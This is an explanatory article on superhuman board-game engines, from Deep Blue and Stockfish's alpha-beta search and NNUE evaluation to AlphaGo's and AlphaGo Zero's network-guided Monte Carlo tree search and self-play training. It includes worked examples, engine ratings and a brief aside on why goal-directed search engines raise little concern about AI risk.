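# Superhuman game-tree search engines, from Deep Blue to AlphaZero and MuZero

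## What a game-tree search engine is, and how engines overtook people

A game-tree search engine is a computer program that plays a board game by looking ahead. From the current position, it works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and the moves that might follow. It scores the positions at the end of these sequences and plays the move that leads to the best score. Programs of this kind play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own) far better than any person. The best known are Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine from the 1990s; Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers maintain; and AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, all from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

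Looking ahead is workable in the three games because two players take turns, both see the whole board, nothing depends on chance, and whatever helps one player hurts the other equally. That last property means a single number can describe how a position stands for both sides.

### The parts of an engine

Each legal move in a position leads to a new position, which has legal moves of its own. The game tree is the branching set of positions reachable from the current one. Its root is the current position, and its leaves are the positions where the engine stops searching. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply are two plies.

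An engine needs four components to choose one legal move using such a tree. The environment model gives the position that follows from a given position and move. In most engines this is simply the rules of the game, which programmers write in by hand. The search procedure determines which branches to follow and how far, and carries the scores back to the root. The evaluation function scores a position without searching further. The objective is the quantity that the search maximises, which is ultimately the result of the game.

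Some of these parts can be built as physical circuits. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) divides the machine's chess chip into a move generator, an evaluation function and a search control. Most of the environment model is in the move generator, an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square of the board, that computes every legal move at once. The objective has no circuit of its own. It is implemented through the convention that higher scores are better for the side to move, and through the comparisons the search uses to decide which scores to keep.

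The input is as narrow as the output. Stockfish 19 checks every position and command it receives, and if one is invalid, it prints an error message and exits.

### Minimax, worked by hand

Minimax is the rule that turns scores at the leaves into a choice of move. Higher scores are better for the engine. A position where the engine is to move gets the highest score among the positions that follow it, and a position where the opponent is to move gets the lowest, because each side will pick the move that is best for itself.

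Suppose the engine has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has two replies to each. The search stops after the reply, and the evaluation function gives the six leaves these scores:

| Engine's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The calculation runs from the leaves upward. After A the opponent would choose the first reply, since 3 is worse for the engine than 5, so A is worth 3. After B the opponent would again choose the first reply, and B is worth 2. After C the second reply is the better one for the opponent, and C is worth 4. The engine then takes the largest of the three:

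max( min(3, 5), min(2, 9), min(6, 4) ) = max(3, 2, 4) = 4

It plays C. B has both the highest score in the table, 9, and the highest average over the replies, 5.5 against 5 for C and 4 for A. Minimax still rejects B because a competent opponent would never allow the 9.

If the scores at the leaves are accurate, the engine gets at least 4 by playing C, and it gets 6 if the opponent blunders and plays the first reply. But suppose the evaluation function has overrated the position after C and the second reply, which is really worth 2. Then A was the right move, and a two-ply search could not have shown it. A programmer can write a better evaluation function or make the engine search deeper, so that it scores positions nearer the end of the game, where scoring is usually easier.

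An engine that could search to the end of every line of play would need no evaluation function, because every leaf would be a win, a draw or a loss. The tree is too large for this. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, a retrospective on AlphaGo, puts the number of possible moves per turn at around 35 in chess and 250 in Go. At 35 moves a turn, a chess game of forty moves a side could go about 10^123 ways. Six plies lead to 1.8 billion positions in chess and 244 trillion in Go. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. At that speed, searching all of them would take about 15 seconds in chess and about 22 days in Go.

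Engines therefore rely on shortcuts. Deep Blue's were mostly ways of skipping branches and an elaborate hand-written evaluation function. DeepMind's programs use neural networks that supply a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability, which is high for moves that look promising. The value estimates the final result from the current position. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) says the policy represents which action is best to take and the value represents how good the current position is. In the tree above, a value network would supply the six scores at the leaves, and accurate scores would let the engine stop searching sooner. A good policy network reduces the number of moves the engine looks at. At the root, it might give C a probability of 60%, A 30% and B 10%, so that the search spent little time on B.

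### The matches

Chess engines caught up with the best human players slowly. In 1988 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue from Carnegie Mellon University, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. In 1996 Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and lost 4–2, though the score was 2–2 after four games. To prepare for that match, its builders tested a smaller version, with 24 chess chips instead of 216, against three other grandmasters. It beat Ilya Gurevich, drew with Patrick Wolff and lost both games to Joel Benjamin. Campbell and colleagues recall that Benjamin's wins did much to convince them to make him their consultant.

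Deep Blue, with 480 redesigned chips, won the May 1997 rematch 3½–2½. A one-point margin over six games would, on its own, be weak evidence that the machine was the stronger player.

Go took almost two decades longer. Before AlphaGo, the best programs had reached only the level of human amateurs, in large part because of the 250 possible moves per turn. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, three times the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. In the second game against Lee, observers first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, but it turned out to be decisive. When Lee retired in 2019, he gave the strength of AI as his reason.

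Shogi followed in 2017, when the program Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, who then held the Meijin, one of the oldest and most prestigious shogi titles. After that, there was little left to learn from playing people, and DeepMind measured its later programs against other programs.

| Year | Engine | Game | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Chess | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 3½–2½ |
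| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | 4–1 |
| 2017 | Ponanza | Shogi | Amahiko Sato, holder of the Meijin title | 2–0 |
| 2018 | AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Other engines | Superhuman at all three, after learning by self-play |
| 2019 | MuZero | Chess, shogi, Go, Atari video games | Other programs | Level with AlphaZero at the board games, without hand-coded rules in its search |

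### Where engines stand at the end of 2026

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating means nothing by itself. Only the difference between two ratings does, because it predicts a score. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results, so a player who keeps scoring above expectation gains points until the expected score matches their results.

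The top human players have similar ratings. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first in the international chess federation's December list, at 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind him. By the rating formula, Carlsen should score 51.7% against either of them.

The current release of the strongest chess engine is Stockfish 19. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates the official version to 5 September. The developers report a gain of up to 44 points over Stockfish 18 in their own tests, which corresponds to a score of about 56% against the older version. They also report that it wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the sides switched.

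The best-known competition between engines is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). In its latest final, which closed Season 29 in the spring of 2026, a development version of Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. This was Stockfish's 19th title and its 12th in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The runner-up in each of the previous six seasons was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method.

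The organisers choose lopsided openings, so those 23 losses do not mean that Stockfish plays a quarter of its games badly, or that Reckless is nearly as good as the score suggests. The African Chess Confederation explained in a report on the 2022 final that engines had become so strong that only a heavily biased starting position could separate them. One side therefore begins with a comfortable advantage, and the two engines take turns playing that side. Sometimes the bias is so great that whichever engine has the better side wins. In the 2018–19 final, by contrast, 81 of the 100 games were draws.

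It is hard to say how far today's engines are above Carlsen, because their ratings are not on the human scale. The testing site Stefan Pohl Computer Chess lists Stockfish 19 at 3905, which is 1,101 points more than Carlsen has. Taken literally, that gap means Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a thousand games. But the site's author set the 3905 by hand as an anchor for his list. He writes that engine chess has had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since engines became superhuman, and he calls his figures "Celo", for computer Elo, to keep people from comparing them with human ratings.

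Other lists put the anchor elsewhere. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, a list from another group of testers, rates Stockfish 18 on a single processor at 3612, about 800 points above Carlsen. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same version at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and 3829 in Chess324, a milder version. He strongly advises readers to look at several lists. The ratings differ because of the choice of anchor, hardware, time limits and variant, and engines and grandmasters don't play each other regularly enough to tie any of them to the human scale. The gap is usually given as 800 to 1,100 points, but that figure is nominal. The gap is undoubtedly very large, since under the Elo formula, a human rated even 800 points lower would be expected to score only about one point in a hundred games.

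### Two questions

Such an engine is goal-directed in a simple sense, because it chooses a move based on the outcome it predicts. In the small tree above, the engine plays C because of where C leads, and it would play another move if the scores at the leaves favored that move. Engines may not meet every stricter definition of having a goal. Still, much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that fit the simpler description, with a fixed objective and a better-than-human ability to find actions that serve it.

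Yet almost nobody worries about Stockfish, which anyone can download for free and run at home. AlphaGo's victory did unsettle people. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive whom ITPro interviewed, remembers "surprise, awe, and some discomfort", but he describes shock at how original the play was, not fear of what AlphaGo might do next. Weakness cannot explain why such strong goal-directed search alarms almost nobody, so the explanation must lie in what the engine's model covers, what its objective rewards, or what it can output.

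Deep Blue and AlphaZero search with rules that programmers wrote, and those rules describe only the board. MuZero learns its model of the environment from experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as a step toward general-purpose algorithms, with possible uses in robotics and industry, where nobody can write down the rules in advance. If earlier engines were harmless because hand-coded rules confined them to their games, that reason does not apply to MuZero.

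## Alpha-beta search and hand-written evaluation: Deep Blue and Stockfish

In Deep Blue and the early versions of Stockfish, people wrote the rules, the search and the evaluation function by hand. Both engines use alpha-beta search, which gets the same score as minimax but skips branches that cannot change the choice of move. In *Computer Chess and Search*, Marsland (1991) dates the first published account of such skipping to 1958 and adds that John McCarthy's group at MIT may have had the idea earlier.

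### How alpha-beta skips branches

Alpha-beta search keeps two numbers as it works through the tree. Alpha is the highest score the engine can guarantee from the branches searched so far, and beta is the lowest score the opponent can hold it to. Alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity. Once the search finds that a position's score lies outside the range between them, it abandons that position, because one of the players would never let the game reach it.

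Alpha-beta handles the two-ply tree from the minimax example as follows:

1. It scores both replies to A, gets 3 and 5, and finds that A is worth 3. Alpha rises to 3.
2. It scores the first reply to B and gets 2. The opponent can now hold the engine to 2 after B, so B is worth at most 2, whatever the other reply scores. A already guarantees 3. The search drops B without ever scoring the 9. This is a cut-off.
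3. It scores the first reply to C and gets 6, so C might still beat A. It has to score the second reply as well, which gives 4. C is worth 4, and the engine plays it.

The search scored five leaves instead of six and reached the same decision. Beta has no effect in a tree this shallow, but from the third ply on it causes cut-offs in the same way at positions where the engine is to move.

The number of leaves skipped depends on the order in which the search tries the moves. If it had started with C, alpha would have been 4 from then on, and it could have rejected A and B after the first reply to each, scoring only four leaves in total. If it had tried B, then A, then C, it would have had to score all six.

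Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975 how much the best possible order saves. In a tree with W legal moves in every position and a depth of D plies, minimax scores W^D leaves. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. The two powers correspond to two things the search must prove. To show that the engine can get at least a certain score, it needs one engine move in each position but every reply to it. To show that the engine can't get more, it needs every engine move but only one good reply to each. The two sets of leaves have one member in common, the end of the line in which both sides play their best moves, and hence the −1.

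With 35 moves per position and eight plies, the formula gives 2 × 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249 leaves. Minimax would have to score 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion. At Deep Blue's average speed in the 1997 match, alpha-beta with perfect ordering would take about a fortieth of a second and minimax about five hours. Perfect ordering roughly doubles the depth an engine can reach for the same work.

No engine orders moves perfectly, since one that could always identify the best move would not need to search, so programmers rely on good guesses. Engines try captures first because a capture often refutes a bad move. If a move has just refuted one line, they try it early in similar positions. Engines also search to one ply, then two, then three, using the best moves from each round to order the next. Marsland reports that the first people to try this were surprised that the whole series often took less time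 than searching straight to the final depth. It works because the engine stores its results in a transposition table, a memory of positions it has already searched. The table also saves work when different move orders lead to the same position.

### Deep Blue's search

Deep Blue ran on 30 IBM computers, or nodes, each controlling 16 chess chips. One node, the master, searched the top of the tree. It passed the positions at the end of its search to the other nodes, which searched a few plies further and passed their own end positions to the chips. In a typical middlegame, the chips searched the last four or five plies.

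The nodes ran ordinary software, which the team could change at will, and had a transposition table. The chips were much faster, but they had no such table, and their circuits fixed the general form of the search. The software used each chip as an elaborate evaluation function that took a position and returned a score already reflecting several plies of search.

A single chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 480 of them should have been able to search about a billion. Campbell and colleagues report much lower speeds: about 100 million for positions full of threats and close to 200 million for quiet ones, with a sustained peak of 330 million. Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, puts the sustained speed at about 200 million, but the average measured during the match, 126 million, better reflects how fast the machine ran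 against Kasparov.

Alpha-beta itself causes much of the efficiency loss in parallel search. A cut-off depends on what the search has already found, so processors that start on many moves at once do work that a single processor would have skipped. Deep Blue often had to finish searching the first move in a position before it could divide the rest among its processors. In the team's tests, 24 chips were about 18 times as fast as one in quiet positions, but only 7 times as fast in positions with many long forcing sequences.

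A three-minute search still reached an average depth of 12.2 plies along every line. At 126 million positions a second, a search of that length can cover about 23 billion positions. By the formula above, the smallest possible alpha-beta tree of 12 plies has 3.7 billion leaves. Plain minimax would have needed about 850 years to search 12 plies at the same speed.

However deep the search, a fixed limit can stop it in the middle of an exchange. If the last move within the limit is queen takes pawn, the engine appears to have won a pawn, even if the opponent's next move would take the queen. Quiescence search continues past the limit with only the most disruptive moves, mainly captures and some checks, until the position is quiet enough to score. Deep Blue's chips ran this search. The team limited how many checks each side could give, and the software aborted any chip's search that grew beyond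 8,000 positions.

Deep Blue also looked further along forcing lines, where one side makes a threat and the other has only one or two sensible answers. The team became convinced of the need for this when Deep Blue's forerunner, Deep Thought, lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper than the machine. But extending the search after every forcing move makes the tree grow explosively, so the team used a system of credits. A forced move gave its side a credit of a fraction of a ply, in steps of a quarter, and the search went deeper only once a side had accumulated enough. With the threshold at 2, a credit of 2.5 extended the search by one ply and a credit of 3.25 extended it by two. The other side then had to give up the same amount of credit.

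These extensions made the search about two plies shallower everywhere else and its depth very uneven. Campbell and colleagues tested a one-node version on two positions from the match. In the twelfth round of deepening, the software searched at least 8 plies on every line and up to 23 or 24 on the most forcing ones. Including the plies searched by the chips, they estimate that the longest lines reached between 29 and 40 plies.

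### Where the chess knowledge was

The search needed a good way to score the leaves. Deep Blue's evaluation function was essentially a sum of values for the patterns its chip found on the board. The chip could recognise about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements around the king. It computed the large, simple terms, such as the worth of the pieces, in one clock cycle. If the resulting score was close enough to matter, the chip scanned the board column by column for the rest.

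The rules for rooks show how detailed the evaluation was. A rook is usually worth more on a column with no pawns in its way. For every column, the chip looked up a value based on whether either side had a pawn there, how well the enemy guarded the far end, how many rooks could use the column and how near it was to the centre. A rook behind a pawn that could open the column by capturing an enemy pawn got about half the value of a rook on an open column. Campbell and colleagues write that this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

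People set most of these values by hand. Hsu said he aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books, and then to invent terms for every known weakness of computers. The team added some features after the 1996 loss to Kasparov and others after practice games against Benjamin. They used automatic methods in just two places. One program searched for features whose exact weights made little difference, which suggested that the features needed refining. Another adjusted the weights for the pawns that shelter the king, and its results showed that the experts had consistently set them too low.

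| Part of Deep Blue | What people supplied | What computers worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Move generator | The rules of chess, built into circuits | The legal moves in each position |
| Search | Move ordering and a definition of forcing moves | Which lines to cut off or extend, and the resulting scores |
| Evaluation function | About 8,000 patterns and most of their values | Which patterns were present, and their sum |
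| Opening book | About 4,000 positions, chosen mainly by Benjamin | Overnight checks of every position |
| Extended book | 700,000 grandmaster games and a formula for rating their moves | A bonus for each move that grandmasters had played |
| Endgame tables | The rules of chess | Which side loses, for every position with up to five pieces |

The extended book let human practice influence the search directly. A move that strong players had chosen often, recently and with good results received a bonus of up to half a pawn, and when one move's bonus was far ahead of the others, Deep Blue could play it without searching. The endgame tables, by contrast, contained exact results that computers had worked out exhaustively, without relying on experts. They played no critical role against Kasparov. Only the fourth game came near an endgame that would have needed them, and the chips' built-in patterns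 already covered it.

The team used a table labelled "contempt" to adjust the score of a draw according to the opponent and the state of the match. Because the search maximised whatever score it was given, it would steer toward draws in one game and away from them in another.

### From Deep Blue to Stockfish

Stockfish began in 2008 as programmer Marco Costalba's version of the open-source engine Glaurung. It needs no special chips. It still uses a form of alpha-beta search, but it takes risks that Deep Blue's designers avoided. They wanted their machine to examine every line to some minimum depth, which they called "insurance".

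Alpha-beta search discards only moves that cannot affect the result, but Stockfish also uses forward pruning, which discards moves that are probably bad and so can miss a good one. In null-move pruning, the engine pretends that the side to move passes its turn. If that side's position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the search drops the branch. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing but has to move. Futility pruning skips moves near the leaves of the search tree that seem to have no chance of raising the score enough to matter. Discussions listed in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Stockfish* show that the engine was already using both methods by 2011.

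In 1991 Marsland advised programmers to avoid most forward pruning as unreliable, though he thought the null move promising. But ten years later, Campbell and colleagues conceded that pruning might have significantly improved Deep Blue's search. Stockfish's developers settle such questions by experiment. Since 2013 they have used Fishtest, which runs games on volunteers' computers between a version with a proposed change and one without it. By June 2018 it had 1,130 volunteers.

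Until 2020 Stockfish's evaluation function was hand-written, like Deep Blue's, with terms such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Its replacement came from shogi, where most strong programs at the time scored a position by adding up learned weights for arrangements of three pieces. This was fast, but *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) points out that a plain sum cannot directly express that an arrangement is useful in some situations and not in others. A neural network can, but the large networks then in use needed graphics processors and were too slow for an alpha-beta engine, which scores positions one at a time on an ordinary processor.

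Nasu's answer was NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network. Each of its 125,388 inputs is 1 if a particular combination of a king's square and another piece's placement is on the board, and 0 if not. The first layer turns these inputs into 256 numbers for each player's point of view. Three much smaller layers then turn the resulting 512 numbers into 32, then another 32, then a single score.

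Over 99.9% of the weights, about 32 million, are in the first layer, but the network rarely has to recompute it in full. Because every input is 0 or 1, the layer's output is just a starting value plus one column of weights for each input that is 1. When a move turns position p into position q, most of the inputs stay the same, so

v(q) = v(p) − (columns for inputs that change to 0) + (columns for inputs that change to 1)

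where v is the layer's output before the network limits each number to the range from 0 to 1. If a piece other than a king moves to an empty square, the engine subtracts one column and adds another for each player's view. A king move is more expensive, because that king's square is part of every input on its side. Nasu chose the size of the network so that a program could search as many positions per second as it did with the old weighted sum.

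Shogi programmers had borrowed from Stockfish for about five years and had almost nothing to offer in return, according to YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a page by the developer of a leading shogi engine. A programmer known as Nodchip then brought NNUE from shogi to Stockfish in 2019, and the official version adopted it in August 2020. In one test reported in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network won 24,193 games against the hand-written evaluation, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a score of 63% and a lead of 93 Elo points. Both versions searched with alpha-beta, so the gain came from better scoring of the leaves. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports a larger gain for the finished release, which also included other changes to the engine.

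Stockfish's developers kept the hand-written evaluation for a few more years before deleting it. Chessprogramming Wiki dates the removal to Stockfish 16 (June 2023), while Stockfish's own announcement dates it to version 16.1 (February 2024). The developers' wiki, quoted in the Lichess forum thread *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*, puts the deletion in August 2023, which fits the later release. By then the hand-written function was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network.

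People still write the rules and the search, but they no longer specify what makes a position good. The first chess networks were trained on millions of positions scored by moderate-depth searches, so a single pass through the network approximated the result of such a search. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela Chess Zero network. They still choose the network's inputs, and added threatened pieces in Stockfish 18 and pairs of pawns in Stockfish 19.

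### Where the method breaks down

Any search with a limited depth is prone to the horizon effect, in which the engine worsens its position with moves that only push an inevitable loss past the point where the search stops. In an example from Marsland, a white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal, and Black is bound to lose the queen. Black can block the diagonal with a pawn and, when the bishop takes it, block again with another. Four such sacrifices fill eight plies. An eight-ply search that stops there still finds the queen on the board, so its score suggests that Black has saved the queen for four pawns, when Black will actually lose the queen as well.

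Quiescence search and extensions make the horizon problem less common. Deep Blue's credit system was partly an attempt to follow such delaying moves until they ran out. But Deep Blue's design also created a horizon problem, because its software and chips searched by different rules and could assess the same line differently.

Fortresses are harder to deal with. In a fortress, the side with fewer or weaker pieces has arranged them so that the other side can never break through. A person can often see this quickly by asking what the attacker could do. An engine that counts the attacker's extra pieces finds an advantage at every leaf, even if it searches a few plies deeper. The search can detect the draw only when the fifty-move rule comes within reach. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which can be as many as 100 plies away.

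The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a constructed position in which White has extra rooks that can achieve nothing and Black can keep moving the king. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until the fifty-move draw is close enough for its search to find.

Fortresses also occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero reached a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish scored the position +7 in its own favor. Its score then stayed above +3, which normally corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. Without any search, a large network trained by Monroe and Chalmers gave a 76% probability of a draw and put 93% of its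 policy on the only move that held the position. The example shows that an enormous search can leave a wrong evaluation uncorrected, though Monroe and Chalmers chose it to showcase their own network, and a single game is little evidence of how often Stockfish makes this mistake.

Engines made the same error before they used neural networks. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw with best play, using a modified Stockfish from the years of hand-written evaluation. The engine gave scores of up to +6 to positions that were completely equal. Some error was likely because its evaluation was designed for the full board, but the proof shows the error without relying on another engine's evaluation. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues note that people can solve most of the known puzzles that engines get wrong, despite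 being much weaker players overall, and that such positions are becoming rarer.

Stockfish's developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions, but their announcement gives no measurements. They credit refinements to the search, including one that adjusts the network's scores according to patterns found during the search. According to one commenter on the essay, the weakness lasted so long because every change to Stockfish has to pass Fishtest's games, fortresses are rare in those games, and the strength gained by detecting them had not been worth the extra code. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a version that handled fortresses correctly but played slightly worse overall.

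## Search guided by a neural network: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Alpha-beta search made chess programs superhuman, but it never worked well in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives the length of a typical game as 150 plies in Go and 80 in chess, with about seven times as many legal moves at each ply in Go. Those figures imply about 10^360 possible games of Go. Even with perfect move ordering, an eight-ply alpha-beta search would have to score 7.8 billion leaves in Go, compared with 3 million in chess.

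The leaves are also harder to score in Go than in chess, where counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and whether a group survives can depend on fighting that is still dozens of moves away. Many researchers believed that a good evaluation function for Go was too hard to build.

Go programmers used rollouts to score positions. In a rollout, the program quickly plays a game against itself from the position to the end, choosing moves at random or by a simple rule. The position's score is the average result of many rollouts. Rollouts alone were enough for superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble, but only for weak amateur play in Go. From 2006, programmers combined rollouts with a growing game tree, and this method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), brought Go programs up to strong amateur level.

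### One simulation, step by step

MCTS builds its tree through repeated simulations, each following a single path down from the current position. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use a simple version with a neural network and no rollouts. For every move in the tree, the search stores the number of simulations that have passed through it (n), the sum of the values they returned (W), their average (Q = W/n) and the probability the network's policy assigns to the move (P). Values range from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

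1. **Select.** Starting from the root, the search picks the move with the highest score under the selection rule below, goes to the position that follows, and repeats this until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expand.** It adds that position to the tree and lists the legal moves there, each with n, W and Q at zero.
3. **Evaluate.** The network processes the new position once. Its policy supplies P for each of the new moves, and its value output supplies a single number, v. If the game is already over, the search uses the actual result instead.
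4. **Back up.** The search returns along the path to the root. For each move on it, n goes up by one, v is added to W, and Q becomes the new average. The sign of v flips from one ply to the next, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

When the engine runs out of time or simulations, it plays the move with the most visits. A high average over two or three simulations may be a fluke, but a move collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. After the opponent replies, the engine keeps the part of the tree that follows from the new position and continues searching from there.

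### The selection rule

At each position on the way down, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. Each visit to a move shrinks its own bonus and slightly raises the bonus of every other move.

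Suppose c is 1.25 and the search has visited two moves a total of 16 times, so √N is 4. The remaining probability is spread over moves too unlikely to matter here.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.25 × 0.2 × 4 / 11 = 0.09 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.25 × 0.6 × 4 / 7 = 0.43 | 0.83 |

A has the better average, but the search explores B because the policy gives B three times the probability and the search has tried it less. If B's average stayed at 0.40, the search would choose B eleven times in a row before going back to A. The bonuses matter less as the visits add up. After 800 simulations with the same averages, A would have about 611 visits and B about 189, so the engine would play A despite its lower probability from the policy.

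Although MCTS averages simulation results, it avoids the error in the earlier minimax example, where move B was bad despite having the best average over the opponent's replies. It does this by applying the selection rule to the opponent's replies too, from the opponent's side. As simulations accumulate, more and more of them go through the reply that refutes the bad move, and the move's average falls toward its minimax score.

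*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, argues that averaging is also better suited to neural networks than minimax is. A network sometimes gets a position badly wrong. Minimax can carry the largest such error to the root, whereas the errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions. This is plausible, but the preprint reports no experiment that isolates the effect. Stockfish has since combined alpha-beta with a neural network, so the errors don't make alpha-beta unworkable.

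### AlphaGo learned from people first

DeepMind trained the components of AlphaGo one after another:

1. **A policy network trained on human games.** It learned to predict the next move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the human player's move 57% of the time. The best earlier program managed 44%.
2. **A fast policy for rollouts.** This one was right only 24% of the time, but it needed 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds.
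3. **A policy network improved by self-play.** It started as a copy of the first network and played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves of the winning side more likely and those of the losing side less likely. The result beat the original network in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an MCTS program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move.
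4. **A value network.** It learned to predict who would win from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game. When DeepMind had tried using whole human games, the network had memorised their results, because neighbouring positions are almost identical and share the same winner.

During play, AlphaGo scored each new leaf with both the value network and one rollout to the end of the game, then averaged the two scores. Silver and colleagues also tested each method alone. With only the value network, AlphaGo was already stronger than every other Go program, but the version that combined them won at least 95% of its games against the versions that used only one method.

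AlphaGo's search took its move probabilities from the first network, which was trained to imitate human players, rather than from the stronger one produced by self-play. AlphaGo played better that way. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more moves worth checking, while self-play had concentrated the network on a single best move.

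The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, but it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

### What AlphaGo Zero left out

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a successor to AlphaGo that starts from random play and learns only from games against itself.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero |
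|---|---|---|
| Human games | 30 million positions | None |
| Input | The stones, plus features that people designed | The stones in the last eight positions, and whose turn it is |
| Networks | Separate policy and value networks | One network with two outputs |
| Score of a leaf | Value network and rollout | Value output only |

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It used four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older version used 48.

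Self-play was only one cause of that result. DeepMind also gave AlphaGo Zero a more modern network, and measured its effect by training several designs on the same games. The newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

To see what human data contributes, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54% against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within the first day of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same kind of network and training, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and the rollouts. These comparisons are strong evidence that a Go program can do without human examples. They are weaker evidence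 on whether the examples do any harm, since Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in several ways.

### Self-play as policy improvement

AlphaGo Zero can teach itself because its search plays better than the network that guides the search. In the example above, the network preferred B, but 800 simulations favoured A. Training moves the network toward the result of the search, the better network then guides a better search, and the loop repeats:

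1. The engine plays a game against itself and runs a full search before each move. It records each position and the share of visits that each move received, written π.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player to move.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its policy, p, is closer to π and its value, v, is closer to z.
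4. The engine plays new games with the adjusted network.

The training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from these targets:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is a sum over the moves a and is smallest when p equals π. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. Here θ stands for all the network's weights and k is a constant.

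In the example, the network gave move A 0.2 and move B 0.6, and the search ended with about 0.76 and 0.24. The second term is therefore −(0.76 × log 0.2 + 0.24 × log 0.6) = 1.35. If the network matched the search exactly, the term would fall to 0.55. If the network had predicted v = 0.6 and the player to move went on to win, the first term would add (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

The results of finished games keep the training loop from merely reinforcing the network's initial errors. At first the network's values are noise, and only simulations that reach the end of a game return reliable information. The network learns to judge positions near the end, and searches can then use those judgements to assess slightly earlier positions.

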